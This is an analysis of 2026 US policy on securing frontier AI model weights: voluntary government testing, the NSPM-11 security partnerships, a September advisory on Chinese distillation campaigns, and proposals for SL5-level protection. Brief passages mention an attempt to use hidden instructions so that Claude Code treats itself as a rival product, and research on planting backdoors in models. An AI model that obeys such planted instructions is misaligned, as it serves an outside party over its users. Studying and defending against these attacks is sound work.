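The order lets developers decide whether to show the government a model and whether to release it. It creates no penalty for declining to show a model, and section 3 cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Brennan Center concluded that a developer could apparently release a model even if the government's concerns remained unresolved.

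Officials have taken the same position in public. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in July, a White House official denied that the administration had cleared it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. Google's July 21 statement gives this view some support, since the company said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release and reported no conflict.

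But the ban on licensing applies only to section 3, so it does not restrict the government's powers under other laws, such as export controls. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A company that believed officials were running a licensing system could not sue under the order, though it could still argue that no law gave officials the power to run one.

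Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreigners from accessing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which led Anthropic to withdraw both models. The department had apparently acted on a tip from another company, without waiting for the classified tests. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, describes the episode as a reminder that the government can also compel what companies offer voluntarily. A developer can therefore face restrictions even if it declines testing, but if it accepts, it may at least hear about a problem before launch.

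Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request. It had already been showing the model to the government for about a month. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected a limit of around 20 partners or government approval of every customer.

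The delay in GPT-5.6's public release was meant to let US intelligence agencies identify threats before hackers and hostile governments got the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information. OpenAI released it publicly on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. This was legally accurate, since no known order compelled the company. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products, and it said that this kind of government access should not become the "long-term default". A company in this position can refuse a request, but it has to consider what consequences might follow. The framework did not yet exist in June, so clearer rules may have made later requests more predictable.

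Developers also face financial pressure to take part in testing. The government buys AI and funds research, and Campus Technology noted that developers would have little commercial choice if contracts came to depend on taking part. Ropes & Gray predicted that testing would become the standard of care that customers and courts expect, even from companies that never agreed to it. By October, the legal publication Lawfare had published an article on the subject with "de facto" licensing in its title (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

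The most serious claim came on December 6, when VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios, that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". According to VandeHei, the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down, which he compared to a secret regulatory regime. If officials can reject a model, they have a power that the order says section 3 does not give them.

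VandeHei named no models, dates or sources for this claim, so it is hard to assess. "Several" could refer to Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, whose troubles were public by July. An outright rejection would be new, because all three models eventually reached customers. The article also attributed the rejections to the administration as a whole, so it is unclear whether the NSA made these decisions or only supplied the test results.

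Lotz (2026) reported the NSA's reply two days later in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The agency said it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was working with the companies to defend them against foreign intelligence services. In the published statement, it did not say whether the government had rejected any model. VandeHei's article also covered a request that companies pause certain research on breaking encryption, and the NSA's denial may have been mainly about that.

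Public evidence suggests that developers have more choice about submitting a model for testing than about delaying its release. There is no publicly documented case of the government forcing a developer to submit a model, but the government has held up releases twice, once by legal order and once by a request that OpenAI accepted reluctantly. This also matters for protecting models from theft, because the NSA both evaluates the models and warns companies about spies. A developer that fears restrictions may share its models late and be less open about reporting a break-in.

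### Why testing does not protect the weights

A test of hacking ability measures how much harm a model could do, but it does not show whether the model's weights are secure, which depends on who can reach them and how. A model could score far above the NSA's threshold even if its developer stored the weights carelessly. The order lists protecting intellectual property from foreign theft among its aims, but section 3 sets no security standard for developers. Its cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements are conditions on the government's access, meant to protect a company's secrets while officials examine the model.

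The results could still help with security. A developer that learns its model is covered has a reason to move the weights to better-protected systems before finishing the model, and the NSA could watch more closely for foreign interest in that company. The public order includes neither step, though the unpublished framework may contain more.

Early access also creates another place to secure, and the added risk depends on the form of access. If officials use a model through the developer's own service, the weights do not move. A spy who stole an official's login could question the model but not copy its weights. This could still do harm when the model has no safeguards, as is often the case in CAISI's tests, because the spy could use the model without restriction and collect its answers for distillation.

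Testing on government computers is riskier for the weights because it may require a second copy of them. That copy would have its own administrators, backups and repair staff, which give a thief more ways to steal the weights. A second copy adds this risk even on a classified network with no link to the internet, which may well be safer than the developer's own network. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, but it is not publicly known whether any developer has handed over weights for this purpose.

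Each trusted partner gives spies another possible way in. If each of 20 partners independently had a 1% chance of losing a login to a spy during the preview, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A short list of partners is therefore safer than a long one, even if every partner is careful. The real figures are unknown, and a developer can reduce the risk by monitoring use and cutting off suspicious accounts.

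Information about the tests needs protection too. A foreign service could use a list of covered models to identify the weights most worth stealing, and detailed results to learn what those weights could be used for. Ropes & Gray advised developers to study the terms on confidentiality and intellectual property closely before giving the government access. Participating companies can read those terms, but outsiders cannot tell whether the government's safeguards are as strict as the developers' own.

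## The June 2026 memorandum on security partnerships

On June 5, 2026, three days after the order on model testing, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of it concerns how the military and the intelligence agencies buy and use AI. A White House fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes the memorandum's purpose as equipping soldiers and intelligence officers with the best systems. One paragraph, section 4(c), covers protecting the companies that build those systems.

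### What section 4(c) requires

Section 4(c) directs the NSA director, acting through the AI Security Center, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The director shares this task with the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), and they had 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to carry it out. The section names distillation as one of the dangers. It does not mention model weights, though they clearly fall under "cutting-edge AI technologies".

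The officials "shall" develop partnerships, but the partnerships "may" include any of these forms of help:

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint AI red-team exercises
- help with vetting personnel
- joint security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centers
- technical support similar to what defense contractors receive

Section 4(c) sets no minimum number of partners and no security standard, so the agencies could comply by signing narrow agreements with a couple of companies. It also sets no budget, and the whole memorandum depends on funding from Congress. Companies face no penalty under Section 4(c) for declining, and they cannot sue to get help.

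Section 4(c) does not name some of the offices most useful to a developer, including the FBI and CISA. The FBI may still take part, since the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the parts of it that belong to the intelligence community. The Commerce Department is not among the memorandum's addressees, although its testing center, CAISI, had agreements with five developers by then. Agencies must coordinate their approaches to companies only "when practicable", so a developer could discuss its network with the NSA, its unreleased models with CAISI and a suspicious employee with the FBI, with no assurance that the three would share what they learned.

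### The NSA's services for defense contractors

Technical support is the easiest item on the list to picture because the NSA already provides it to military contractors. According to the NSA, its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which also houses the AI Security Center, offers them four free services.

| Service | What it does | How it could help protect weights |
|---|---|---|
| Protective DNS | Blocks connections to web addresses known to be malicious | Cuts off malicious software that contacts a known address |
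| Attack surface management | Scans the systems a company exposes to the internet | Finds an unpatched server before an intruder does |
| Threat intelligence collaboration | Supplies nonpublic intelligence and a chance to discuss it | Tells the security team what to look for |
| Continuous autonomous penetration testing | Runs automated attacks against the internal network | Reveals how an intruder could move toward the weights |

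Protective DNS shows how an agency can use secret information to protect a company without revealing it. Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. An enrolled contractor sends these lookups through the service, which checks them against commercial threat data and the NSA's own findings (DoD Cyber Crime Center, 2024). If an address is listed as a threat, the connection fails, and the contractor doesn't have to be told how the NSA knew about it.

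Enrollment takes little effort. A contractor confirms that it is eligible and signs a framework agreement, according to an NSA leaflet (2024). The leaflet quotes one customer who configured a firewall for the services within fifteen minutes. An NSA official told ClearanceJobs that the Defense Department's chief information officer pays for the program and that private firms supply the services under contract. Subcontractors and suppliers also qualify, so an AI developer with defense work may already be eligible. Section 4(c) would matter more to a developer without such work.

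The NSA also benefits, because it analyzes the contractors' DNS data to learn how foreign states are targeting them. The NSA says the service was at one point processing 70 million lookups a day. A frontier developer may find this arrangement harder to accept than a maker of aircraft parts would. Lookup records show which outside services a company's computers contact and when, and the developer would be giving them to a spy agency while trying to sell its models abroad.

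The basic services may also add little for frontier developers. The official quoted by ClearanceJobs said that small and medium-sized firms would gain mainly from better everyday security, and large contractors from threat intelligence. Frontier developers are more like the large contractors. They can buy scanning and filtering from commercial suppliers, but not what the NSA intercepts abroad. None of the four services would stop an employee from carrying data out on a storage drive, and blocking malicious addresses does not prevent distillation, because whoever is copying the model uses an ordinary customer account.

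### The other forms of help

**Threat intelligence** could include the specific warnings that agencies could not give at workshops. For example, a security team that knows the address of a server used by a foreign intelligence service can immediately search its logs for it. The NSA could also share the names of companies that resell access to US models, which would help developers counter distillation. Such details are often classified, in which case only staff with clearances can receive them.

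In **red-team exercises**, skilled people act as attackers. AI companies usually use "red-teaming" to mean trying to make a model misbehave, while security staff use it to mean trying to break into a network. Section 4(c) could cover both, but only a network exercise shows whether someone could steal the weights. The Defense Department already offers contractors "adversary emulation", which analyzes how vulnerable an organization is to particular attackers. In an exercise at an AI company, NSA staff might copy the methods of one foreign intelligence service, try to reach a dummy file the size of a real model, and then show the company which alarms failed to go off. That would be far better evidence than the discussions in the 2024 tabletop exercises. However, the company would be revealing its weaknesses to an agency that also breaks into networks.

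**Personnel vetting** by the government could draw on what intelligence agencies know about an applicant's foreign contacts. A company can call references and check criminal records, but it cannot get this information itself. The memorandum leaves open whether the government would check names against its files or sponsor full clearances, and what would happen to an employee it had doubts about.

**Joint research** would suit defenses that no single company has a commercial reason to develop, or that require secret knowledge of how states attack. Hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave a system is a plausible candidate, since RAND places it at SL4, the level meant to stop routine state operations. The Energy Department probably has the most to offer because its national laboratories have long experience with classified research. This research can take years, so it would mainly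 protect later generations of models.

**Data-center security** involves other companies, because cloud providers own many of the buildings where developers train and run their models. The memorandum allows partnerships that improve the security of data centers, and the owners remain responsible for guards, fences and locks. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) overstated the text by describing it as directing agencies to guard frontier models and data centers. The NSA's four contractor services are all digital, so they offer no ready model for physical security.

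### Continuity with the Biden administration's memorandum

NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in October 2024. NSM-25 carried out a requirement of his 2023 executive order on AI, as the law firm Covington explained in *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Like NSPM-11, it promised developers help against spies, directing agencies to give them timely information on cybersecurity and counterintelligence, according to the Biden White House's summary. A month earlier, the NSA was already choosing a few frontier companies as partners, The Washington Times reported.

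Section 4(c) therefore set a deadline and listed possible activities for an effort that had begun under the previous president. The emphasis on distillation is more recent. Security Management reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, promised in April 2026 to share information about foreign distillation campaigns with US companies and help them coordinate their defenses. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten China's AI laboratories, but the June memorandum did make four senior officials responsible for part of it.

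NSPM-11 may offer companies less than NSM-25 did on intelligence collection. NSM-25 made foreign operations against the US AI industry a top collection priority, according to the same Biden White House summary. Section 4(e) of NSPM-11 orders collection on foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. An agency that studies a Chinese model's capabilities will not necessarily find out who is trying to bribe an engineer at a US AI company. The older priority may survive in classified instructions, but the public text of NSPM-11 does not repeat it.

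Two former officials assessed the change for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, and they differ somewhat in emphasis. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, found more continuity than change in policy for the national security agencies. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, stressed a shift in testing. The Biden administration had relied on voluntary tests through a civilian standards body, whereas NSPM-11 has the security agencies build their own tests and makes reliability a term of the contract. EPIC, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text only pays lip service to constitutional rights. Horowitz's description fits protection against theft better, because policy there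 changed less than the government's demands on its suppliers did.

### The contract terms beside the offer

Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. A company's promise never to use a shutdown switch would not satisfy the rule, which concerns what the company is able to do. The rule followed a dispute in which the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its models.

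The government's interest is understandable, since a commander cannot rely on software that a supplier may switch off. But the rule can conflict with protecting the weights. Suppose a developer finds an intruder stealing weights from computers that serve both its ordinary customers and a military unit. The quickest way to stop the theft is to take those computers offline, but section 2(c) is meant to remove that ability. An urgent security fix could also count as a material change and have to wait for approval.

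The developer could avoid this conflict by giving the military a separate copy of the model on government computers. The developer could then shut down its own systems without affecting the military. But, as with testing on government computers, this would create a second copy of the weights to protect. Contracts could also address the conflict in advance, for instance by allowing an emergency shutdown if a backup system takes over. The memorandum leaves those details to the agencies.

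Section 3(b) requires the defense secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2. The requirement also applies to subcontracts. Companies can lose contracts over more than shutdown switches, because section 2 covers matters as broad as "ideological bias" in AI. A developer may find it hard to predict what officials will count as a pattern.

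Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to one year for reasons that include threat-intelligence sharing. They must report each exception in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. Allowing exceptions for threat-intelligence sharing is sensible, because a foreign government that steals a model gains just as much whether or not the model's owner is on good terms with the Pentagon. But a one-year limit is a poor basis for a relationship that takes time to build, and it is unclear from the text whether an agency head can renew an exception.

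Nguyen reads the partnerships and the penalties as one strategy, in which a government that cannot build frontier models itself uses contracts and security help as incentives and the threat of termination as pressure. If he is right, protection from foreign spies becomes partly a reward for cooperation, and a company in a dispute with the government might lose help when it needs it. The memorandum's text gives some reason to doubt that the help depends on cooperation in this way. Section 4(c) does not require a partner to hold a government contract or accept the terms of section 2, and an agreement to share warnings need not be the kind of contract that section 3(b) covers. Companies will probably judge the offer by how officials treat the first developer that accepts the help and then refuses a contract term.

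### The September advisory on distillation

The clearest public product after the memorandum was a joint advisory on distillation by AI companies based in China, which the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published on September 8, 2026. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from US models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but argue that these companies made unauthorized copying central to their model development.

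According to the advisory, the companies get around US developers' block on customers in China by using "transfer stations", gray-market services that relay requests and hide where they come from. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share each among many developers. When one route is blocked, software automatically switches to another. They also check the quality of the answers for signs that the US company is altering them. MiniMax used hidden instructions to try to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, treat itself as a MiniMax product.

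The agencies recommended that developers look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately run at maximum usage. They also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, to make the copied data less useful, and comparing records with other developers, cloud providers and resellers, because each sees only part of a campaign. Comparing records looks the most promising. Altering answers risks harming honest customers whom a developer wrongly suspects, and the agencies found that copiers test for altered answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already started working together in April, so the advice mainly extends that work to cloud providers and resellers.

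Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and the advisory itself dates R1's release to early that year. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, in which case the dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, but OpenAI publishes that model's weights, so copying from it didn't require a transfer station.

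These errors do not refute the main charge. Anthropic made similar accusations in February and Kratsios accused Moonshot in July, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). It is unclear how independent these accusations are, because the US companies own the records of how their models were queried, and much of the agencies' evidence may have come from them. If so, the advisory is evidence that companies are informing the government, but it is little evidence of how much intelligence the government shares with them.

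The advisory also falls short of a partnership under section 4(c). The agencies cleared it for unrestricted sharing, so the six Chinese companies can read it and adapt. It concerns copying through customer accounts and offers little help against break-ins or recruited employees.

### The October deadline and the December statement

There is no known public announcement of a partnership under section 4(c) by October 3. Kosiba named no partners in the August remarks that Defense One reported. This is weak evidence that the agencies missed the deadline, because the memorandum does not require them to announce partners and the NSA had declined to name the companies it was working with in 2024. A list of partners could also show a foreign intelligence service which companies have the least protection.

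The AI Security Center's public work remained general guidance of the kind it had published since 2024. According to the NSA (2026), the center joined CAISI and other agencies in October 2026 in advising organizations on how to prepare for and manage AI incidents. The center's web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, promises to defend the nation's AI through "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, but its main stated aim is secure AI in national security systems and among defense contractors. The page credits unnamed partnerships with success but describes no results.

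The NSA made its most direct claim on December 8, when it told Axios that foreign intelligence services were targeting the AI companies' "models, research, and people" and that it was collaborating with the companies to defend against them. Lotz reported that the agency also said this collaboration "ensures" that the companies' technology stays secure. The NSA was responding to reports that it had pressed companies to pause research on breaking encryption, so it had a reason to present itself as helping them. It did not immediately respond to a request for further comment, according to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency also did not say whether it had asked for the pause.

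Independent reporting supports the memorandum's account of the threat. Six days earlier, *The New York Times* reported, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, that foreign spies were targeting leading AI companies more often and more aggressively. It named Russia and Persian Gulf states as well as China, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). The newspaper also found that the administration had disbanded a Justice and Commerce Department strike force against technology theft, a crime the NSA can warn companies about but cannot prosecute.

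The NSA is the only direct source for the claim about its help. Some collaboration very likely exists, since the companies could easily contradict a false claim and the NSA had been talking to them since at least 2024. But the statement names no company, program or prevented theft, and it does not mention section 4(c). It would be consistent with the NSA sending weekly classified warnings to every frontier developer or holding occasional meetings with two of them. The word "ensures" is too strong in either case, because Anthropic acknowledged as recently as August that no frontier developer could reliably stop the most capable state attackers.

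Some of the missing information is deliberately secret. The memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days, by September 3, to address "sensitive national security issues". It is not publicly known whether the White House issued the annex, which could cover anything from rules for sharing intelligence with companies to matters unrelated to them. The agencies also had to give the White House standard methods for testing AI by October 3, and parts of those methods may be classified. Other basic facts, such as how many companies have signed up and which forms of help they receive, may be unclassified but unpublished. The NSA could publish both without naming any partners.

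## Proposals for government help against theft by foreign states

The June 2026 memorandum offers help to willing companies but sets no target security level. Researchers have proposed more ambitious forms of help, some of which aim at SL5, RAND's security level for stopping a leading state's top-priority operations.

### What SL5 requires

Much of the difficulty comes from the attacker's resources. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a paper mainly about secret tampering with AI models, puts a top-priority state operation at up to 1,000 people, several years and close to $1 billion. A routine operation by a leading intelligence agency, the kind SL4 should stop, involves about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. A company that moves from SL4 to SL5 therefore has to plan for an attacker with about 100 times as much money, who can try hacking, bribery and burglary at the same time.

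The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has published a detailed plan for reaching SL5. It was written by contributors to RAND's 2024 report on model weights, who helped devise the SL5 standard.

Researchers would notice the requirement for isolated networks most. Staff who need to work directly on the weights would use networks with no outside connection, and everyone else would go through an interface that specialists have checked and that limits how fast data can leave. A researcher on an isolated network cannot download a code library or send a result to an outside colleague until someone has inspected the file and carried it across. The AI models that now write much of the developers' code would also have to run inside the network. A company that sells access to a model must keep working copies of the weights on machines that process customers' requests, so full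 isolation suits unreleased models much better than commercial ones.

Secure hardware depends on suppliers that AI developers do not control. The chips have to resist tampering, avoid leaking signals that attackers could read, and keep weights encrypted or isolated while processing them. According to IFP, the US government has relevant anti-tamper technology but has withheld some of it because it is sensitive. A developer also needs to know where each component came from and who handled it during shipping.

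Thorough vetting of staff can conflict with employment law. IFP expects that the government may have to create exceptions, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power plants, as a precedent. Companies can hire guards and build fences, but they can't run counterintelligence operations. IFP assesses that no existing data center can make full use of frontier models while defending them against a top-priority operation by a leading state.

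IFP proposes a two-to-three-year national effort and estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. The schedule looks optimistic for the buildings, because construction would start only after small prototypes had succeeded. The cost estimate is also hard to interpret, because IFP does not separate the extra cost of SL5 from the cost of the chips, buildings and power that a developer would need anyway.

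Slower research may cost companies more than the construction. If security measures take one hour of each eight-hour day from 1,000 researchers, the company loses the work of 125 people. It may also fall behind competitors that release new models every few months. In its December statement, which Lotz quotes, the NSA promised that its collaboration would let companies develop their technology "at full speed with confidence". That may be true of the help it offers now, but companies could not work at full speed under SL5 as currently imagined.

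Companies also have too little commercial reason to pay for SL5, because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose, using invented figures, that a $2 billion security program lowers the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion and the whole country $50 billion, the program saves the company $500 million on average and the country $5 billion. The company could therefore sensibly turn down a program that is well worth its price to the country.

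Competition makes this worse, since a company that invests heavily in security may lose ground to rivals that don't. IFP gives two examples of weak commitments. Google DeepMind planned to move only to SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI made no concrete security commitments even for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. These examples are from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic has since described defenses well beyond SL2, though they would not stop determined states. Commercial motives appear to be enough to protect weights from most criminals, and the case for public help is strongest for security against more capable attackers.

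### Who pays, who checks and what companies give up

Three other sources cover most of the remaining options. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, compares four ways to raise security across the industry. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), an essay from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, proposes a large partnership between government and companies. Congress took a much smaller step with *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), a provision of the annual defense law that directs the NSA to write security guidance.

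| Design | Who pays | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What a company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP: national sprint | Mostly the government | SL5 is the target, with no duty to meet it | NSA, CIA and military hackers | Secrecy about its weaknesses |
| Mitch and colleagues: enforced standards | Companies | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Government inspectors and hackers | The right to keep operating if it fails |
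| Mitch and colleagues: approval for federal use | Companies that want federal customers | A federal purchasing program | Outside assessors | Federal sales if it fails |
| Mitch and colleagues: industry certification | Member companies | An industry consortium | Outside auditors and a committee | Its certificate and some reputation if it fails |
| Mitch and colleagues: self-regulation with help | Companies, with government expertise | Each company | Nobody, unless the company asks | Very little |
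| Zelikow and colleagues: partnership | Government contracts and private investors | Government, starting with voluntary guidance | Mainly civilian AI institutes | Staff, computing time and perhaps freedom to expand |
| Banerjee and Aarne: red-team exercises | The government | NIST, through voluntary standards | Intelligence agencies and security firms | Secrecy about its weaknesses, and later perhaps the right to refuse |
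| Section 6601: NSA guidance | The NSA | The NSA | Nobody | Nothing |
| Government-run development | Taxpayers | The government | The government | Control of its most advanced research |

The designs that would leave companies the most freedom would also protect model weights the least. The sprint is the exception, because the government would pay for most of the work and companies could decide later how much of it to use.

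### Public money and public work

IFP wants the White House to coordinate work in five areas:

- **Software:** The NSA and CISA would give companies better methods for finding flaws in their code. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop tools to rewrite weak programs and prove mathematically that software does what it should.
- **Hardware:** Agencies would share protective technology, fund new designs and trace the supply chain. They might also list trusted suppliers and keep a reserve of critical parts.
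- **Staff:** CISA and the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency would design a screening process, and employees would learn whom to tell about threats or suspicious approaches.
- **Buildings:** The government would study what an SL5 data center needs, build small prototypes that run models but don't train them, and then build full-size sites.
- **Operations:** Government hackers would regularly attack the most important AI systems, and intelligence agencies would watch for plots against them.

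IFP describes the goal as "optionality," meaning that the country would have SL5 tools ready without making companies use them at once. This answers much of the complaint about slower research, because an isolated data center doesn't slow researchers until they move their work into it. The risk is that officials recognize a dangerous model only after somebody has copied the weights. IFP would reduce this risk by using the prototypes as emergency storage for models that prove critical after training. But the plan leaves open whether the government would eventually require, reward or just permit the use of the new defenses. If their use remained voluntary, competition would discourage companies from moving to SL5 even after the government had paid for the tools.

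Several parts of the plan would be useful even without the data centers. A better method for finding software flaws helps a company at any security level, and a clear contact for staff who receive threats costs little. The hardware research would take longer but could benefit every developer at once. A company that paid for it alone would also be helping its rivals, so the research is a particularly good use of public money.

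Zelikow and colleagues want the government to find out what hostile states and terrorists could do with the most advanced AI, and to prepare defenses. Frontier developers would do most of the work because the government lacks the staff and computers. In return, agencies would help the developers protect data, vet people and investigate spies. Protecting weights is a benefit of this partnership rather than its main purpose, and the essay does not set a security level.

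The essay's authors include Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jason Matheny, who led RAND at the time. The essay recommends government contracts that do not depend on each year's budget, since companies would otherwise hesitate to make large investments for government work. Private investors would still supply most of the capital for AI development. Companies would have to set aside scarce researchers and computing time, and some might create separate subsidiaries for the security work.

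A developer with special government support could use that support to crush competitors. Zelikow and colleagues therefore suggest limits on buying rivals or expanding into neighboring businesses. They also compare frontier developers to railroads, which the law required to serve the public as "common carriers". They think the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, already gives the government enough authority to create the partnership and even compel companies to join. They would prefer that the government attract companies with terms that let them prosper, because staff who oppose a project can leave for another employer or country.

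### Standards with and without penalties

Mitch and colleagues studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity in early 2025. They found that security rules work less well when the body in charge, the requirements, the checks or the penalties are weak. The poor results of the 2023 White House commitments fit this finding, because the commitments had vague requirements and no checks or penalties.

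Under government-enforced standards, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department with power over all developers of high-risk models. Developers would register their models and submit security plans for approval. Inspectors would visit them, and government hackers would test their defenses. Companies that broke the rules would face rising penalties, up to an order to suspend operations. Mitch and colleagues rate this option highest of their four for both security and compliance, and it is the only one whose stated requirements include protection against foreign states. They also expect it to burden companies the most.

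Such an institute would need people who understand both AI systems and foreign spies, and companies pay these people far more than the government does. It would also need lasting support from Congress, which in July 2023 let the authority expire for one of the programs in the study, the security rules for high-risk chemical plants. Even so, a law would be harder to undo than an executive order or a voluntary agreement, and it would prevent careful developers from losing business to less careful competitors.

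Approval for federal use would extend FedRAMP, the program through which the government checks the security of cloud services before agencies buy them. Developers would face stricter requirements for more sensitive uses. The government could impose these requirements through purchasing rules without a new law, but only on companies that want federal contracts. If SL5 were a condition of sale, a developer with millions of other customers might decide not to sell to the government.

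The Pentagon may be moving toward providing such help. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) reported that the bill required the defense secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for certain AI technologies. The framework is meant to reduce risks to the department, so it might protect the copy of a model that the military uses but not the developer's other copies, any one of which would be enough for a thief.

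Industry certification would let developers write rules that fit how they work, and a public register would show who had passed. The payment card industry already runs its own security standard, which Mitch and colleagues included in their study. Card networks can pressure shops to follow the standard because shops need to take cards. An AI consortium could not pressure a developer that stayed out in the same way, unless cloud providers, insurers or large customers required certification. The consortium might also set easy rules to attract members.

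Under self-regulation with government help, each company chooses its own defenses, and agencies could share intelligence, help write standards, test networks and vet staff. Mitch and colleagues rate this option lowest for security and compliance but among the best for keeping burdens light. Their ratings are informed judgments, not measurements. US policy is closest to this option, because the June 2026 memorandum offers nearly the same kinds of help on nearly the same terms. Agencies can start immediately, and their help could protect a cooperative company quite well, but this option does nothing to protect equally valuable weights held by a developer that refuses help.

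### The NSA's security playbook

Members of Congress have tried to get the NSA to write down what it knows about protecting AI from foreign states. The House version of the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), proposed in June, called for an "AI Security Playbook" that would identify weaknesses in AI technologies and strategies for responding to attacks. FedScoop listed two Republicans and two Democrats as leading the House bill. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version that November.

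Neither bill had become law by early 2026. However, the House's intelligence bill for the 2026 fiscal year also contained a section titled "AI security playbook", according to the US Congress text, and a looser version of the idea passed as section 6601 of the defense law on December 18, 2025. The NSA director must develop and publish guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The guidance has to cover three subjects:

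- weaknesses of advanced AI, especially those that make it hard to protect from theft or sabotage
- parts of the supply chain or development process that would help a hostile state if it gained access to them
- ways to detect, withstand and recover from state cyberattacks

The new guidance is closer to what frontier developers need than the NSA's 2024 guidance, which the agency wrote mainly for organizations that run other people's models. The NSA can also issue a classified edition, which could describe how foreign services break into companies. The director may work with companies on a voluntary basis and provide computing resources for security research.

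However, Congress weakened the idea in several ways. Section 6601 omits the progress reports to congressional committees that both bills required. It also drops the House bill's requirement that the NSA consider the government's own part in securing AI. The law requires publication but sets no deadline. As of early December 2026, there was no known public release of guidance under section 6601, though the NSA could have shared a classified version without announcing it. Even an excellent playbook would not lower the cost of SL5 or help companies pay for it.

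### Government hackers as testers

Several researchers want US intelligence agencies to attack AI companies' systems, with permission, because a company can follow every security rule and still be vulnerable. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 1997 exercise, Eligible Receiver, in which an NSA team attacked US military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools. The team exposed serious weaknesses, and the results led the Pentagon to create the organizations that eventually became US Cyber Command.

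Under the proposal, intelligence agency teams would try to break into the systems that hold training data, run the computers and build the models. Separately, specialized companies would assume that a break-in had succeeded and try to corrupt a model without the developer noticing. They would do this on test systems, since corrupting a real training run could waste millions of dollars.

Banerjee and Aarne split the work because few people are expert in both network intrusion and machine learning. They mainly worry about a state planting hidden instructions in a US model, but the break-in exercises they propose would be just as useful against theft, because an intruder who can reach a developer's training systems may well be able to reach the weights stored there.

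The program would start with one or two volunteers and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, it could become mandatory for developers that have large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. A gradual start is sensible because agencies and companies would need to agree on what the testers may access and who sees the results. Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the results and sharing anonymized lessons with all participants. But if only a few companies take part, they may easily guess whose weakness a lesson describes.

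IFP proposes tougher quarterly tests in which NSA, Cyber Command and CIA teams would use physical break-ins, deception and zero-days. Some tests would give the attackers an employee's login to see whether the company could stop a disloyal insider. Companies would have to fix critical problems quickly.

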